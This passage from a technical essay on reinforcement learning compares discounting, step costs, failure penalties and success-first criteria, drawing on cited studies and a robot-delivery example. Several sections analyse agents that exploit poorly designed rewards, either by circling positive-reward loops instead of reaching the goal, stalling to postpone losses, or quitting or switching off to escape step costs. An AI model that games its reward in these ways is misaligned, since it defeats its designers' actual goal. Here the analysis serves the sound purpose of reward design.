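Combining the two schemes doesn't change the ranking either. With a goal reward of 1 and a discounted step cost c, a policy's average score is

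(1 + c/(1 − γ)) × V_γ − c/(1 − γ)

This rises with V_γ for any c, so adding a step cost of this kind can't make a discounted agent's best policy faster. A designer who finds the agent too slow has to lower γ instead.

The equivalence fails if a failure can end the run, because the step costs then stop. At γ = 0.9, a robot that gets down the stairs incurs the step cost three times and scores −0.271. A robot that breaks on the second step scores −0.190, which is higher than the score for arriving. If the robot could switch itself off in the office, it would score 0, which is better than any successful run.

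The remedy is to charge a further 1 for a failure that ends the run. A failure at step F then scores γ^F − 1 − γ^F = −1, the same as an endless stay in a dead end. For a general step cost c, the charge has to be c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, leaving it out reverses the choice between the robot's two routes:

| Reward scheme at γ = 0.99 | Stairs | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the street | 0.873 | 0.913 |
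| Step cost of 0.01, no charge for a crash | −0.029 | −0.087 |
| Step cost of 0.01, further charge of 1 for a crash | −0.127 | −0.087 |

Freire and Delgado's river problem meets the condition because every step costs 1, including each step after an agent is caught in the waterfall. They note that, because all dead ends have the same cost per step, the discounted criterion approaches the highest success probability as γ approaches one, with or without a goal reward.

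Two schemes that rank policies identically can still differ in how easily a program learns from them. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied programs that start with no knowledge of where the goal is. Earlier work had concluded that the search could take exponentially long even when actions have no random effects. Koenig and Simmons proved that penalising each action is enough to make the search tractable. If all estimates start at zero, a goal reward gives the program nothing to learn from until its first success. With a step cost, the estimate for each tried action falls below zero, so untried actions look better.

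### Step costs without discounting

Now suppose the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and pays an undiscounted cost c for every step. A policy's value is

p − c × E[run length]

With a step cost c, each extra step offsets a fixed number of percentage points of success probability, whereas under discounting the exchange depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. If failed runs last as long as successful ones, the fast route (0.80, 5 steps) and the safe route (0.95, 20 steps) are equally good at c = 0.01. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, the switching point in c would fall to 0.001, but the switching point in γ would stay at 0.9886. With a step cost, the spread of arrival times also has no effect on the choice as long as the average length stays the same.

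Ayoub and colleagues state that in their setting a small negative reward per step is equivalent to discounting. For successful runs this is nearly right when γ is near one. But an undiscounted step cost also charges for failed runs, which a discounted goal reward leaves at zero. Suppose two language models each answer half their questions correctly, using 100 tokens for every correct answer. One also uses 100 tokens for a wrong answer and the other uses 1,000. Their discounted payoffs are equal, but with a cost of 0.0001 per token the first scores 0.490 and the second 0.445. (A later section covers length penalties for language models.)

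### When quitting is better

An undiscounted step cost can make quitting better than trying to reach the goal. For example, if the goal reward is 1 and a policy succeeds with probability 0.5 in runs that average 20 steps, a step cost of 0.03 gives it a value of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. An agent that can end the run at once for a score of 0 does better by quitting. For this policy, the same is true of any step cost above 0.025. A discounted goal reward alone never makes quitting strictly better, because no run can score below zero.

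A designer would sometimes want the robot to give up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the gate on the robot's ramp has jammed for good, and otherwise each push opens it half the time. Each failed push is further evidence of a jam. With a step cost of 0.03, the robot should push up to eight times and then quit. After seven failures, the next push has a 3.3% chance of opening the gate, but after eight the chance is only 1.7%. If the goal reward is discounted instead, the robot should keep pushing forever, because any chance of success is worth more than quitting.

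The robot is right to give up if the step cost of 0.03 is the price of electricity relative to the value of the delivery. But if the designer chose 0.03 only to make the robot hurry, the robot will abandon tasks that the designer wanted it to attempt. Some planners use an explicit penalty for giving up, which a later section describes.

An agent has no reason to quit if its step costs end only when it reaches the goal. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) considers this arrangement for robots that might fall into traps, such as staircases indoors or steep slopes outdoors. It shows that with undiscounted step costs, the plan with the highest expected reward reaches the goal whenever that is possible. Neither discounted step costs nor discounted goal rewards guarantee this. The paper explains why by treating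 a discounting agent as one with a convex exponential utility, which makes it optimistic in the face of uncertainty.

The guarantee holds because a robot in a trap incurs step costs forever, so any plan with a chance of falling into one has an infinite expected cost. But if every available plan carries some risk of this, they all have infinite expected cost, and the criterion can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 99% risk. ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* considers only "proper" policies to avoid infinite costs, but defines them too loosely. Its definition requires only a positive probability of being at the goal at some finite time. A policy that reaches the goal in half its runs and enters a dead end in the other half meets that definition, yet its expected cost is infinite. Freire and Delgado use a stricter definition, in which a proper policy reaches the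 goal from every state with probability 1.

### Penalties for failure

Suppose the agent gets 1 for success and −1 for failure, both discounted. At γ = 0.99, a loss after 5 steps counts as −0.951 and a loss after 50 steps as −0.605. The agent therefore gains by postponing its losses as well as by hurrying its wins, and it will give up some chance of winning to do so. Compare two policies:

- **Direct:** succeeds with probability 0.50, and every run ends after 5 steps.
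- **Stalling:** succeeds with probability 0.40 after 5 steps, and otherwise fails after 50 steps.

At γ = 0.99, the direct policy is worth 0 and the stalling policy is worth 0.017, so the agent prefers the stalling policy even though it fails more often. Without discounting, the direct policy is still worth 0, but the stalling policy is worth −0.20.

Postponing a loss can be useful. In a lost chess position, a longer game gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake. When the loss is certain, postponing it only takes up time.

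A failure penalty can also stop the agent from trying, even without discounting. Standing still forever scores 0, while a policy that always ends in success or failure scores p − D × (1 − p), where p is the probability of success and D is the size of the penalty. Standing still is therefore better when p is below 0.5 if D = 1, and when p is below 0.9 if D = 9. A designer who raises the penalty to make the robot careful may instead stop it from attempting the task.

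A discounted step cost counteracts the incentive to stall. At the moment of failure, a one-step delay adds a step cost of c but reduces the penalty by D × (1 − γ). The agent therefore gains by postponing failure if D is larger than c/(1 − γ), and by failing sooner if D is smaller. If D is exactly c/(1 − γ), the charge that made step costs equivalent to discounting, the timing of a failure makes no difference. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, that value of D is 1. The total loss is then also 1 whether the agent fails after 5 steps (0.049 in step costs and 0.951 in penalty) or after 50 (0.395 in step costs and 0.605 in penalty).

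### Rewards that make the goal unattractive

Designers sometimes reward progress towards the goal because an agent rewarded only at the end has little to learn from at first. If the agent can collect the rewards for progress repeatedly without finishing, reaching the goal may reduce its total reward.

Suppose every step pays r, and the goal pays G and ends the run. An agent that goes round in circles forever collects r/(1 − γ). Compared with that, reaching the goal after T steps changes its total by

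γ^T × (G − r/(1 − γ))

Finishing is therefore worthwhile only if G is larger than r/(1 − γ). For r = 0.5, the goal has to pay more than the following amounts:

| γ | Goal reward must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 500 |
| 1 | no finite reward is enough |

In a goal-only problem, raising γ far enough makes the agent put success first. Here the same change can make it avoid the goal.

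A conversion in the ICLR Blogposts article expresses the same preference as a success probability. It applies to a problem with rewards between 0 and 1, and stops the run with probability 1 − γ at each step. A stopped run counts as a success with probability equal to the reward for that step, so the overall chance of success is the discounted total reward multiplied by 1 − γ. An agent that circles forever for 0.5 per step succeeds in half its runs. At γ = 0.99, an agent that collects only a single reward of 1 at the goal succeeds in at most 1% of them. The agent therefore maximises its chance of success in the converted problem by staying away from the original goal.

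### Trainers who gave too much praise

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone found this behaviour in programs that learn from human trainers. The trainer watches the program act and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it, and the program records these as 1 and −1. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they call a loop with a positive total reward a "positive circuit". Similar loops appeared in earlier work on reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning. One example is a 1998 paper on a program learning to ride a bicycle.

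People tend to reward more than they punish. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of those trainers were teaching programs that played Tetris poorly, clearing fewer than ten lines a game.

Their first test used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took records from 19 trainers, built a model of the rewards each would give, and trained a program on each model for 4,000 runs at a range of discount factors. With all 19 models at γ = 1, and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99, the car never reached the top within the limit of 400 steps during the last 500 runs. With every model, the program still collected more predicted reward per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it had not failed to learn. However, the trainers had originally taught a program with γ =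 0, and they might have given different rewards to one with a higher γ.

A second experiment removed this mismatch. Forty-two people recruited online each taught a simulated robot to navigate a grid of 30 cells, with the discount factor set in advance to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Each session ended after the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as γ rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), though each group had only 7 to 10 people. In 35 of the 42 cases, the rewards created at least one circuit with a positive total reward, so a robot that maximised its undiscounted total would never have finished. Trainers did adapt, and most of those at γ = 0.99 and above punished more than they rewarded. One trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

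These results help explain why most earlier projects with human trainers had used low discount factors. Several used values between 0.7 and 0.9, and one group's method used 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted to 13% of its value.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, then let the robot keep collecting rewards after reaching the goal. It went back to the start, and the program treated this as one continuous run. Across 107 trainers, success was about equally common at every γ below one. Robots trained with a higher γ also learned more about where the goal was. When the experimenters blocked the usual path after training, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots at γ = 0.99 still found the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

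The remedy worked less well with a program that mainly updated its estimates for cells near the robot, as many learning programs do. At γ = 0.99, robots running this program took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for robots that updated every cell equally. Knox and Stone suspect that praise raised the estimates for familiar cells and kept the robot near them. They therefore recommended low discount factors for the applications of the time and left high ones to further research.

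Another possible remedy is to make every reward negative, so that the robot can't gain reward by going around a loop. This works if the goal is the only way to end the run. Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal and pointed out that all-negative rewards would then probably teach the robot to fall into it repeatedly, since that is the quickest way to stop the negative rewards. They did not test that prediction separately, but at γ = 0.99 they did compare robots that kept collecting rewards after each ending with robots whose runs ended there. Among robots that updated every cell equally, those that kept collecting were far more likely to reach the goal ten times. When runs did end, the program with local updates did better than the one that came closer to maximising its reward, perhaps because it was less likely to find the loops with positive total reward.

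## Discounted payoff and success rate as measures of an agent

Knox and Stone trained programs on discounted reward and then judged them by whether they reached the goal. The two measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Take two policies:

- **A:** succeeds in 7 of 10 runs on average, always after 10 steps.
- **B:** succeeds in 9 of 10 runs on average, always after 60 steps.

| Measure | A | B |
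|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| Payoff at γ = 0.99 | 0.633 | 0.492 |
| Payoff at γ = 0.999 | 0.693 | 0.848 |

The two payoffs switch order at a discount factor of about 0.995. At γ = 0.99, B's payoff is 0.492, which is its success probability of 0.9 multiplied by a time factor of 0.547. A reader who took this payoff for a success rate would think that B fails more than half the time, when it fails once in ten runs. The payoff would be a success rate only if each unfinished run really had a 1% chance of being stopped at each step.

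One payoff is not enough to calculate the success probability unless the arrival times are known. If every success takes the same time, payoffs at two discount factors are enough to calculate both that time and the success probability. B's two payoffs give 60 steps and a probability of 0.9. When arrival times vary, this method always underestimates the success probability. For example, a policy that also succeeds with probability 0.9, with half its successes after 10 steps and half after 500, has payoffs of 0.410 and 0.718. The same calculation then gives 62 steps and a success probability of 0.76.

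### What the best discounted policy guarantees

V_γ is never more than p, so maximising V_γ guarantees some chance of success. Let p* be the highest attainable success probability, and let L be the mean delay on successful runs of a policy that attains p*.

As an earlier section showed, the discounted optimal policy succeeds with probability at least the most reliable policy's payoff. That payoff is p* times the average of γ^T, and the average is at least γ^L by Jensen's inequality.

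The discounted optimal policy therefore succeeds with probability at least

γ^L × p*

The earlier straight-line bound, p* × (1 − (1 − γ)L), is weaker. For L = 100 and γ = 0.99, it is zero, while the new bound is 37% of p*.

| Mean delay L | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

The bound can hardly be improved if we know only L and γ. Suppose one route always succeeds after 100 steps, and another succeeds after one step with probability 0.37. At γ = 0.99 their payoffs are 0.3660 and 0.3663, so the agent takes the second route and fails in 63% of runs. In other problems the agent succeeds more often than the bound guarantees. With A and B at γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.49, but the agent chooses A, which succeeds with probability 0.70.

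The guarantee also requires perfect optimisation. If training ends with a policy whose payoff is δ below the best, the guarantee drops to γ^L × p* − δ. Raising γ increases the first term, but it can also make learning harder and increase δ.

### Lower factors that improve the result

The strongest argument for discounting when success is the measure is that a lower γ may improve an agent's learning by more than enough to make up for distorting the objective. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found a large effect of this kind in Tetris. The game has no single goal. The player earns a reward for each line removed, and a line counts the same whenever it is removed, so the natural discount factor is 1.

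A Tetris program was trained with approximate value iteration, which estimates values from a limited set of board features instead of storing a value for every position. It was trained ten times at each of several discount factors and scored over 100 games by the number of lines removed, without discounting. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88, it removed slightly more than 20,000 lines per game on average, compared with about 4,000 with γ = 1. The best earlier results from comparable methods were about 6,000.

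Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into a discount error, which comes from solving the problem with the wrong γ, and an approximation error, which comes from solving it imperfectly. Lowering γ increases the discount error and reduces the approximation error. In one of their examples, where the true γ is 0.9, the sum of the standard bounds on the two errors is smallest when γ is about 0.77. They concede that such bounds are loose and may overstate the error a thousandfold when γ is 0.999.

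They therefore offer a second explanation. In Tetris, a player can remove a line about once every 2.5 pieces, but approximation errors enter at every step, so a lower γ should remove more error than reward. This reasoning gives less support for lowering γ when an agent earns nothing until it reaches a single distant goal. At γ = 0.86, a goal 100 steps away is worth less than a millionth of its full value.

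### Planning from too little data

A lower γ can also help an agent that plans with inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a robot knows a route that succeeds with probability 0.80 after 5 steps. It has also tried twenty less familiar routes five times each. Each of these takes 45 steps and succeeds with probability 0.60, but the robot doesn't know that probability.

There is an 80% chance that at least one of the unfamiliar routes has succeeded in all five trials. An undiscounted planner that trusts these records will choose an unfamiliar route when one has a perfect record. If it otherwise keeps to the familiar route, its overall success probability is 0.64. At γ = 0.99, a 45-step route with a perfect record has an estimated discounted value of only 0.636, compared with 0.761 for the familiar route. The discounting planner therefore stays on the familiar route and succeeds with probability 0.80.

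With fifty trials of each route, the chance that any of them looks better than 0.80 is below 2%, so there is little error left for the discount to correct. The discount also helps only because the poorly tested routes are the long ones. If the robot had barely tried the short routes, discounting would push it towards them.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) scored plans at γ = 0.99 but let the planner use a lower factor. They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. The planner estimated the probabilities and rewards from 5 to 50 random runs of ten steps each. With little data, a lower planning factor could produce better plans even when scored at 0.99, and the best planning factor tended to rise with the amount of data. *POMRL* (2022) also reports that the best planning factor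 rises when the planner has more data or better prior knowledge of the environment.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, in which a program fits noise in its data. They count the policies that could be optimal in some environment with a given set of rewards. This count never rises as γ falls, so a planner with a lower γ has fewer policies with which to fit the noise.

That argument doesn't apply to a goal-only problem. For any policy, we can imagine an environment where its actions lead straight to the goal and all other actions lead to a dead end. The policy is optimal there at every positive γ, so lowering γ doesn't rule out any policy. Their analysis also shows that errors in the estimated probabilities build up over fewer steps when γ is lower, and that part still applies.

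Discounting is only one way to limit overfitting. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested lower discount factors, more random exploration and simpler policies, and found that an intermediate setting of each worked best. A designer who cares about success can therefore try to limit overfitting in ways that leave the goal reward undiscounted.

### A chain with the right objective at every γ

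In the Tetris experiment, lowering γ changed both the objective and the difficulty of learning. van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a task that separates these effects. It is a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end, and in every state the agent can try to move left or right. An attempted move succeeds 75% of the time and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, according to the team's own summary, Microsoft Research's *Logarithmic mapping allows for low discount factors* (2019). The reward is 1 at the left exit and −1 at the right exit.

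Always trying to move left is optimal at every positive γ, so discounting doesn't harm the objective here, and any failure must come from learning. To rule out poor exploration as a cause, the experimenters updated the estimates for every state and action in repeated sweeps.

When the program stored a separate value for each state, it performed well at every γ. When it instead used features that each covered two, three or five neighbouring states, updating one state also changed its neighbours, and the program failed below a certain γ. Wider features raised that threshold. The features could still represent the correct values exactly, but the program did not learn them.

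A common explanation is that at a low γ the best action is worth only slightly more than the other one. The team tested this by multiplying all rewards by 100, which also multiplies the differences by 100, and performance hardly changed. They also added 100 to every value, which makes the differences smaller relative to the values, and again saw no significant change.

They concluded that the problem is how much the difference in value between actions varies along the chain. A simpler chain, where moves always work and only the left exit gives a reward, of 1, shows this variation. When the agent is d moves from that exit, moving left is worth γ^(d−1) and moving right first is worth γ^(d+1). At γ = 0.99, the difference between the two actions is 62% as large 49 moves from the exit as it is one move away. At γ = 0.5, the difference is smaller at 49 moves by a factor of more than 10^14. A program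 that shares features between states and aims for errors of similar size everywhere will miss the small differences.

They address this by learning the logarithms of the values. In the simple chain, the logarithms for left and right differ by 2 × ln(1/γ) in every state. With this change, the program learned the optimal policy at every γ they tried, even with the wider features.

van Seijen and colleagues also added the logarithms to DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games. In tuning on six games, standard DQN did best at γ = 0.99 and the modified version at 0.96. The best γ therefore depends on the learning method as well as the task, and a value copied from one program may be wrong for another.

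### Wrong objective or failed training

A lower γ can even improve the objective if the score has a time limit that the agent knows nothing about. With a limit of 50 steps, policy B never succeeds and policy A still succeeds with probability 0.70. An undiscounted agent that is unaware of the limit chooses B and scores zero, while an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses A. Van Seijen and colleagues built a task like this with a limit of 12 steps. At a high γ, the best policy went for a large reward first and ran out of time before it could collect a small one. At a low γ, it took the small reward first and collected both. (A later section covers policies built for a deadline.)

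When a trained agent succeeds less often than a designer hoped, comparing it with a known policy that succeeds more often can help to locate the fault:

- **The known policy has the higher discounted payoff.** Training has failed to maximise its own objective. More data, a different method or a different γ may help.
- **The trained policy has the higher discounted payoff.** The objective prefers the less reliable policy. An agent that learns A at γ = 0.99 when B is available is an example, and better training will not make it choose B.

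An agent can have both faults. Improving the training may then raise its payoff and lower its success rate.

In all these cases, the training γ is a setting to tune, like the size of each learning update. A designer who wants success should compare candidate values of γ by the success rates of the policies they produce. Comparing the policies' discounted payoffs would be misleading, because the same policy scores higher at a higher γ. Policy B, for example, scores 0.492 at γ = 0.99 and 0.848 at γ = 0.999.

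### Programs that discount inconsistently

Many widely used programs do not follow the gradient of the discounted payoff, even when their documentation gives a discount factor. They belong to a family called policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of a policy in the direction that should raise its payoff. For the discounted payoff, that direction is the average over runs of

Σ γ^t × (direction that makes the action at step t more likely) × (discounted value of that action)

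The discount appears twice. The value of an action discounts rewards that come after step t, and the factor γ^t gives less weight to decisions made late in the run. Most programs apply only the first discount. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 200 should have a weight of 0.13, but these programs give it a weight of 1.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the update without γ^t need not be the gradient of any function. In their counterexample, an agent makes two decisions and earns 1 if both are right. This happens with probability x × y, where x and y are the probabilities of choosing correctly at the first and second decisions, each set by its own parameter. The correct update multiplies both parameters' adjustments by γ. Dropping γ^t leaves that factor in the first adjustment but removes it from the second, and no function has a gradient of this form.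 The error is harmless in this case because both adjustments still make the right choice more likely.

In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, omitting the γ^t weights leads to the worst possible result, both with and without discounting. A single parameter sets the chance of choosing the first of two actions in every state. Always choosing the first action earns 1 in the opening state, −2 in the next state and 100 after that, for a total of 99. Always choosing the second earns the same amounts with the signs reversed, for a total of −99. At γ = 0, only the opening reward should count, so the agent should learn the first action. Without the weights, the loss in the second state counts in full and outweighs the opening gain, so the update drives the agent towards always choosing the second action. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and state that longer problems can show the same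 failure at 0.99 or above.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight leave out the explicit γ^t weights, and only one of the accompanying papers mentions the omission. But the theorem does not fully cover all of these algorithms. In an October 2026 revision, they explain that it concerns the basic update with exact action values, while algorithms such as PPO add further changes. They also acknowledge that methods without the weights have worked well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear.

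*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted one. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested whether this bias helps. They trained PPO, with no γ^t weights in the policy update, on six simulated robot tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps per run. They varied only the discount factor in the critic, which estimates values, and scored the robots by total undiscounted reward. The best of the five factors they tried was always below one, and a factor of exactly one usually lowered the score.

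Discounting helps partly because it makes the estimates less noisy. To look for other causes, Zhang and colleagues gave a version of the program extra samples of what could happen next, which should have made its estimates steadier. The extra samples generally did no harm at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they made performance much worse in four of the six tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a neural network has more trouble finding useful features when it must predict rewards far ahead. The tasks reward movement throughout a run, so the results may not hold for an agent rewarded only at a goal.

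For a goal-only agent that can choose its action in each state separately, dropping γ^t from the update does not change which policy is best, because a policy that is best from every state stays best however the update weights those states. The agent still gives up some chance of success for speed, because its action values are still discounted. When states share parameters, as in a neural network, the weights can matter, and the discounted payoff may then be neither what the designer wants nor what the program maximises.

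### Success rates and arrival times

An experimenter who compares agents should report the share of runs that reach the goal within a stated number of steps. This success rate is hard to interpret without the step limit, because the limit can change which agent ranks higher. Within 50 steps, agent A has a success rate of 0.70 and agent B has a rate of 0, but within 100 steps A is still at 0.70 and B is at 0.90. Reporting the rate at several limits shows where the ranking changes.

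*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three world models, programs that predict the results of actions so that a planner can choose among them. It reports how often planning succeeded at two goal horizons and under two step limits. One-step prediction accuracy was a poor substitute for measuring that success. The model with the least accurate predictions was by far the best for long-horizon planning, and choosing the most accurate model would have meant choosing the worst of the three under either limit. With only three models, the study could not determine whether this was due to accuracy itself or to a difference in how much context the models used.

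The number of runs matters too. If an experimenter tested A and B ten times each with a limit of 100 steps, A would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least as often as B. With 100 runs each, the chance would be well under 1%.

The report should give the distribution of times on successful runs alongside the success rate. An agent that fails at hard tasks can have a lower average time, because the average covers only successful runs. Suppose half the tasks take 10 steps and half take 100. An agent that solves all of them averages 55 steps, while one that solves only the easy half averages 10.

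A reader who has the success rate and the arrival times can calculate the discounted payoff at any γ. Runs unfinished at the step limit leave only a small uncertainty. If B's failed runs were unfinished after 100 steps, they could add at most 0.1 × 0.99^101, or 0.036, to its payoff of 0.492 at γ = 0.99.

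## Other ways to weigh success against time

A designer can balance success against speed without using γ. Planning researchers have proposed objectives that treat success and time separately, for example by always ranking success above time or by setting a limit on one of them.

### Success first, then cost

Under the success-first criterion, the policy with the higher success probability p is better, and expected cost only breaks ties. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, averages this cost over successful runs alone:

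cost to goal = E[C given success]

Here C is the total cost of a run, which equals its delay if every step costs 1. The average cost stays finite even if failed runs go on forever, because they don't count towards it. Kolobov and colleagues proposed the same ordering in 2012 for tasks where no finite cost can represent failure. Their example is an ascent of Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death.

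A planner can find the best policy in two stages:

1. Ignore costs and find the highest success probability P*(s) from every state s.
2. Discard every action that would lower this probability. For each remaining action a, replace the probability T(s, a, s′) of moving from s to s′ with T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′) / P*(s), and minimise the expected cost with these new probabilities.

The new probabilities are how often each move happens in successful runs. In the robot's corridor, for example, the chance of entering the ramp becomes 0.96 × 1 / 0.96 = 1 and the chance of entering the storeroom becomes 0. The expected delay is then 5 steps, the average for the corridor's successful runs.

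A planner that minimises expected cost over all runs, including failed ones, can choose a policy that nearly always fails. In one of Teichteil-Königsbuch's examples, two policies succeed with probability 0.95 and a third with probability 0.05. The third policy includes an action with a cost of −1, which counts as a gain, so its expected cost is −0.9, compared with 1.1 for the better of the two reliable policies.

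Teichteil-Königsbuch also tested discounted costs on a grid where doors can close for good and trap the agent. Getting trapped costs more per step on the more reliable route. Even with γ above 0.99, the policy with the lowest discounted cost succeeded less often than the success-first policy. In two standard competition problems, where all dead ends cost the same, discounting found the success-first policy when γ was above 0.3 in one problem and above 0.95 in the other.

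The weakness of putting success first is that the agent will accept any delay for any gain in probability, however small. Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, give the example of a traveller who is at home at 11 a.m. and has to be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998. A success-first traveller leaves now, and would do the same if the difference were one in a billion. A discounting agent also leaves now if γ is close enough to one, but at a lower γ it would accept the small extra risk of leaving later.

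### A price for giving up

If failure has a finite penalty, the agent can compare that penalty with the cost of continuing. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone with an expensive ticket to a concert in another city that evening. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a regular flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert would waste only the price of the ticket, which is less than the cost of the jet, so the regular flight is the sensible choice.

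The obvious way to model this is to charge a penalty D when the agent enters a dead end. But this can make a state with some hope of success look worse than a dead end. Suppose the only action in a state costs ε × (D + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise to a dead end. The expected cost is

ε × (D + 1) + (1 − ε) × D = D + ε

which is more than D. Raising D doesn't help, because the state always costs ε more than the dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up anywhere for D, so the cost J(s) of a state satisfies

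J(s) = min{D, lowest value over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(s′)]}

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action. Ordinary planning algorithms can solve this equation with little change.

The fast route succeeds with probability 0.80 after 5 steps, and the safe route succeeds with probability 0.95 after 20. If each step carries a penalty of 1, failure carries a penalty of D, and failed runs take as long as successful ones, the expected penalties are 5 + 0.2D and 20 + 0.05D. They are equal at D = 100, and a larger D favours the safe route. In general, each percentage point added to the success probability offsets D/100 extra steps, whatever the initial probability.

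For any one problem, a large enough D gives the success-first policy. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but they say a guess usually works. With D = 500, they got the success-first policy on all 21 problems they tried from planning competitions, at least ten times faster than by solving the success-first problem directly.

When D is too small, the success rate can be arbitrary. In one of their examples, an action that costs 3 always reaches the goal, while an action that costs 1 reaches it half the time. At D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner could return either policy. The agent may also give up on a goal it is certain to reach. With D = 500 and a cost of 1 per step, it would quit rather than walk 501 steps. Freire and Delgado prove that for every fixed D there is a problem in which the less reliable policy has the lower cost, just as there is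 for every fixed γ.

### A required success probability

A designer who finds it hard to choose a penalty for failure may still know what probability of failure is acceptable. The designer can then minimise E[C] subject to p ≥ r, where r is the required success probability.

Suppose r is 0.90. The fast route falls short of this and the safe route exceeds it, so the quickest way to meet the requirement on average is to choose between them at random. If the agent takes the safe route with probability ⅔, it succeeds with probability 0.80/3 + 2 × 0.95/3 = 0.90, and a run takes 15 steps on average instead of the safe route's 20. This meets the requirement over many runs, but a customer whose parcel goes by the fast route has only an 80% chance of receiving it.

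Between the two routes, each extra percentage point of success takes one more step. The requirement therefore has the same effect as an undiscounted penalty of 0.01 per step, which makes the routes equally good. If the safe route took 2,000 steps, the requirement would still force the agent to use it two-thirds of the time, and each extra percentage point would take 133 more steps. A designer who sets the success rate has to accept however many steps it takes.

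A fixed requirement on the probability of success may be impossible for any policy to meet. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) avoids this problem by minimising expected cost among the policies with the highest attainable success probability. Its expected cost includes the cost of failed runs, which the earlier success-first criterion leaves out. A later variant, α-MCMP, requires only a fraction α of the highest attainable probability, so the agent can accept a lower probability of success to reduce cost.

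Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, also want to give the human operator direct control over this trade-off. They combine a guaranteed success probability with a cost that depends on reaching the goal. If this cost is averaged only over successful runs, the agent can lower it by abandoning slow runs. Suppose the corridor is the robot's only way out and the required success probability is 0.93. A robot that quits after five failed pushes at the gate succeeds with probability exactly 0.93, and the average delay of its successful runs falls from 5 steps to 4.84 only because it no longer finishes the slowest runs.

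Discounting the costs creates a different problem. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, show that there may be no cheapest policy among the most successful ones. In their example, the agent can wait for free or pay 1 to move to the goal. If it moves with probability δ at each step, it is certain to arrive eventually, and its expected discounted cost is

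δ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

At γ = 0.99, this is 1 if the agent moves immediately, 0.50 if δ is 0.01, and 0.09 if δ is 0.001. The agent can always lower the cost by waiting longer, but if it waits forever it never reaches the goal. Adding a penalty for waiting doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to delay. If the penalty is 0.1 per step and γ is below 0.9, the total cost of waiting forever is less than 1, so the agent still gains by delaying.

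Savas and colleagues prove that a policy can always get as close as desired to the lowest possible cost. To construct one, they find the lowest-cost policy that uses only actions consistent with the highest success probability, then add a small chance of taking each of the other actions that meet this condition. The resulting policy can be very slow. To bring the cost in their example below 0.001 at γ = 0.99, an agent that moves with the same probability at every step needs about 100,000 steps on average, while an agent that could count steps would only have to wait 688 before moving.

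### A deadline

A limit on time turns the problem round. The agent maximises the probability of reaching the goal within h steps, Pr(T ≤ h). For the robot in the office, the best route depends on h:

| Steps allowed | Stairs | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.9525 |

With nine steps left, the robot should take the corridor. If someone blocks the office door for three steps, the robot has six left and should take the stairs. It is still in the same office, but it now accepts a higher risk of crashing because it has less time. The planner therefore needs a separate action for every combination of state and time left.

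The discounted payoff is a weighted average of these probabilities:

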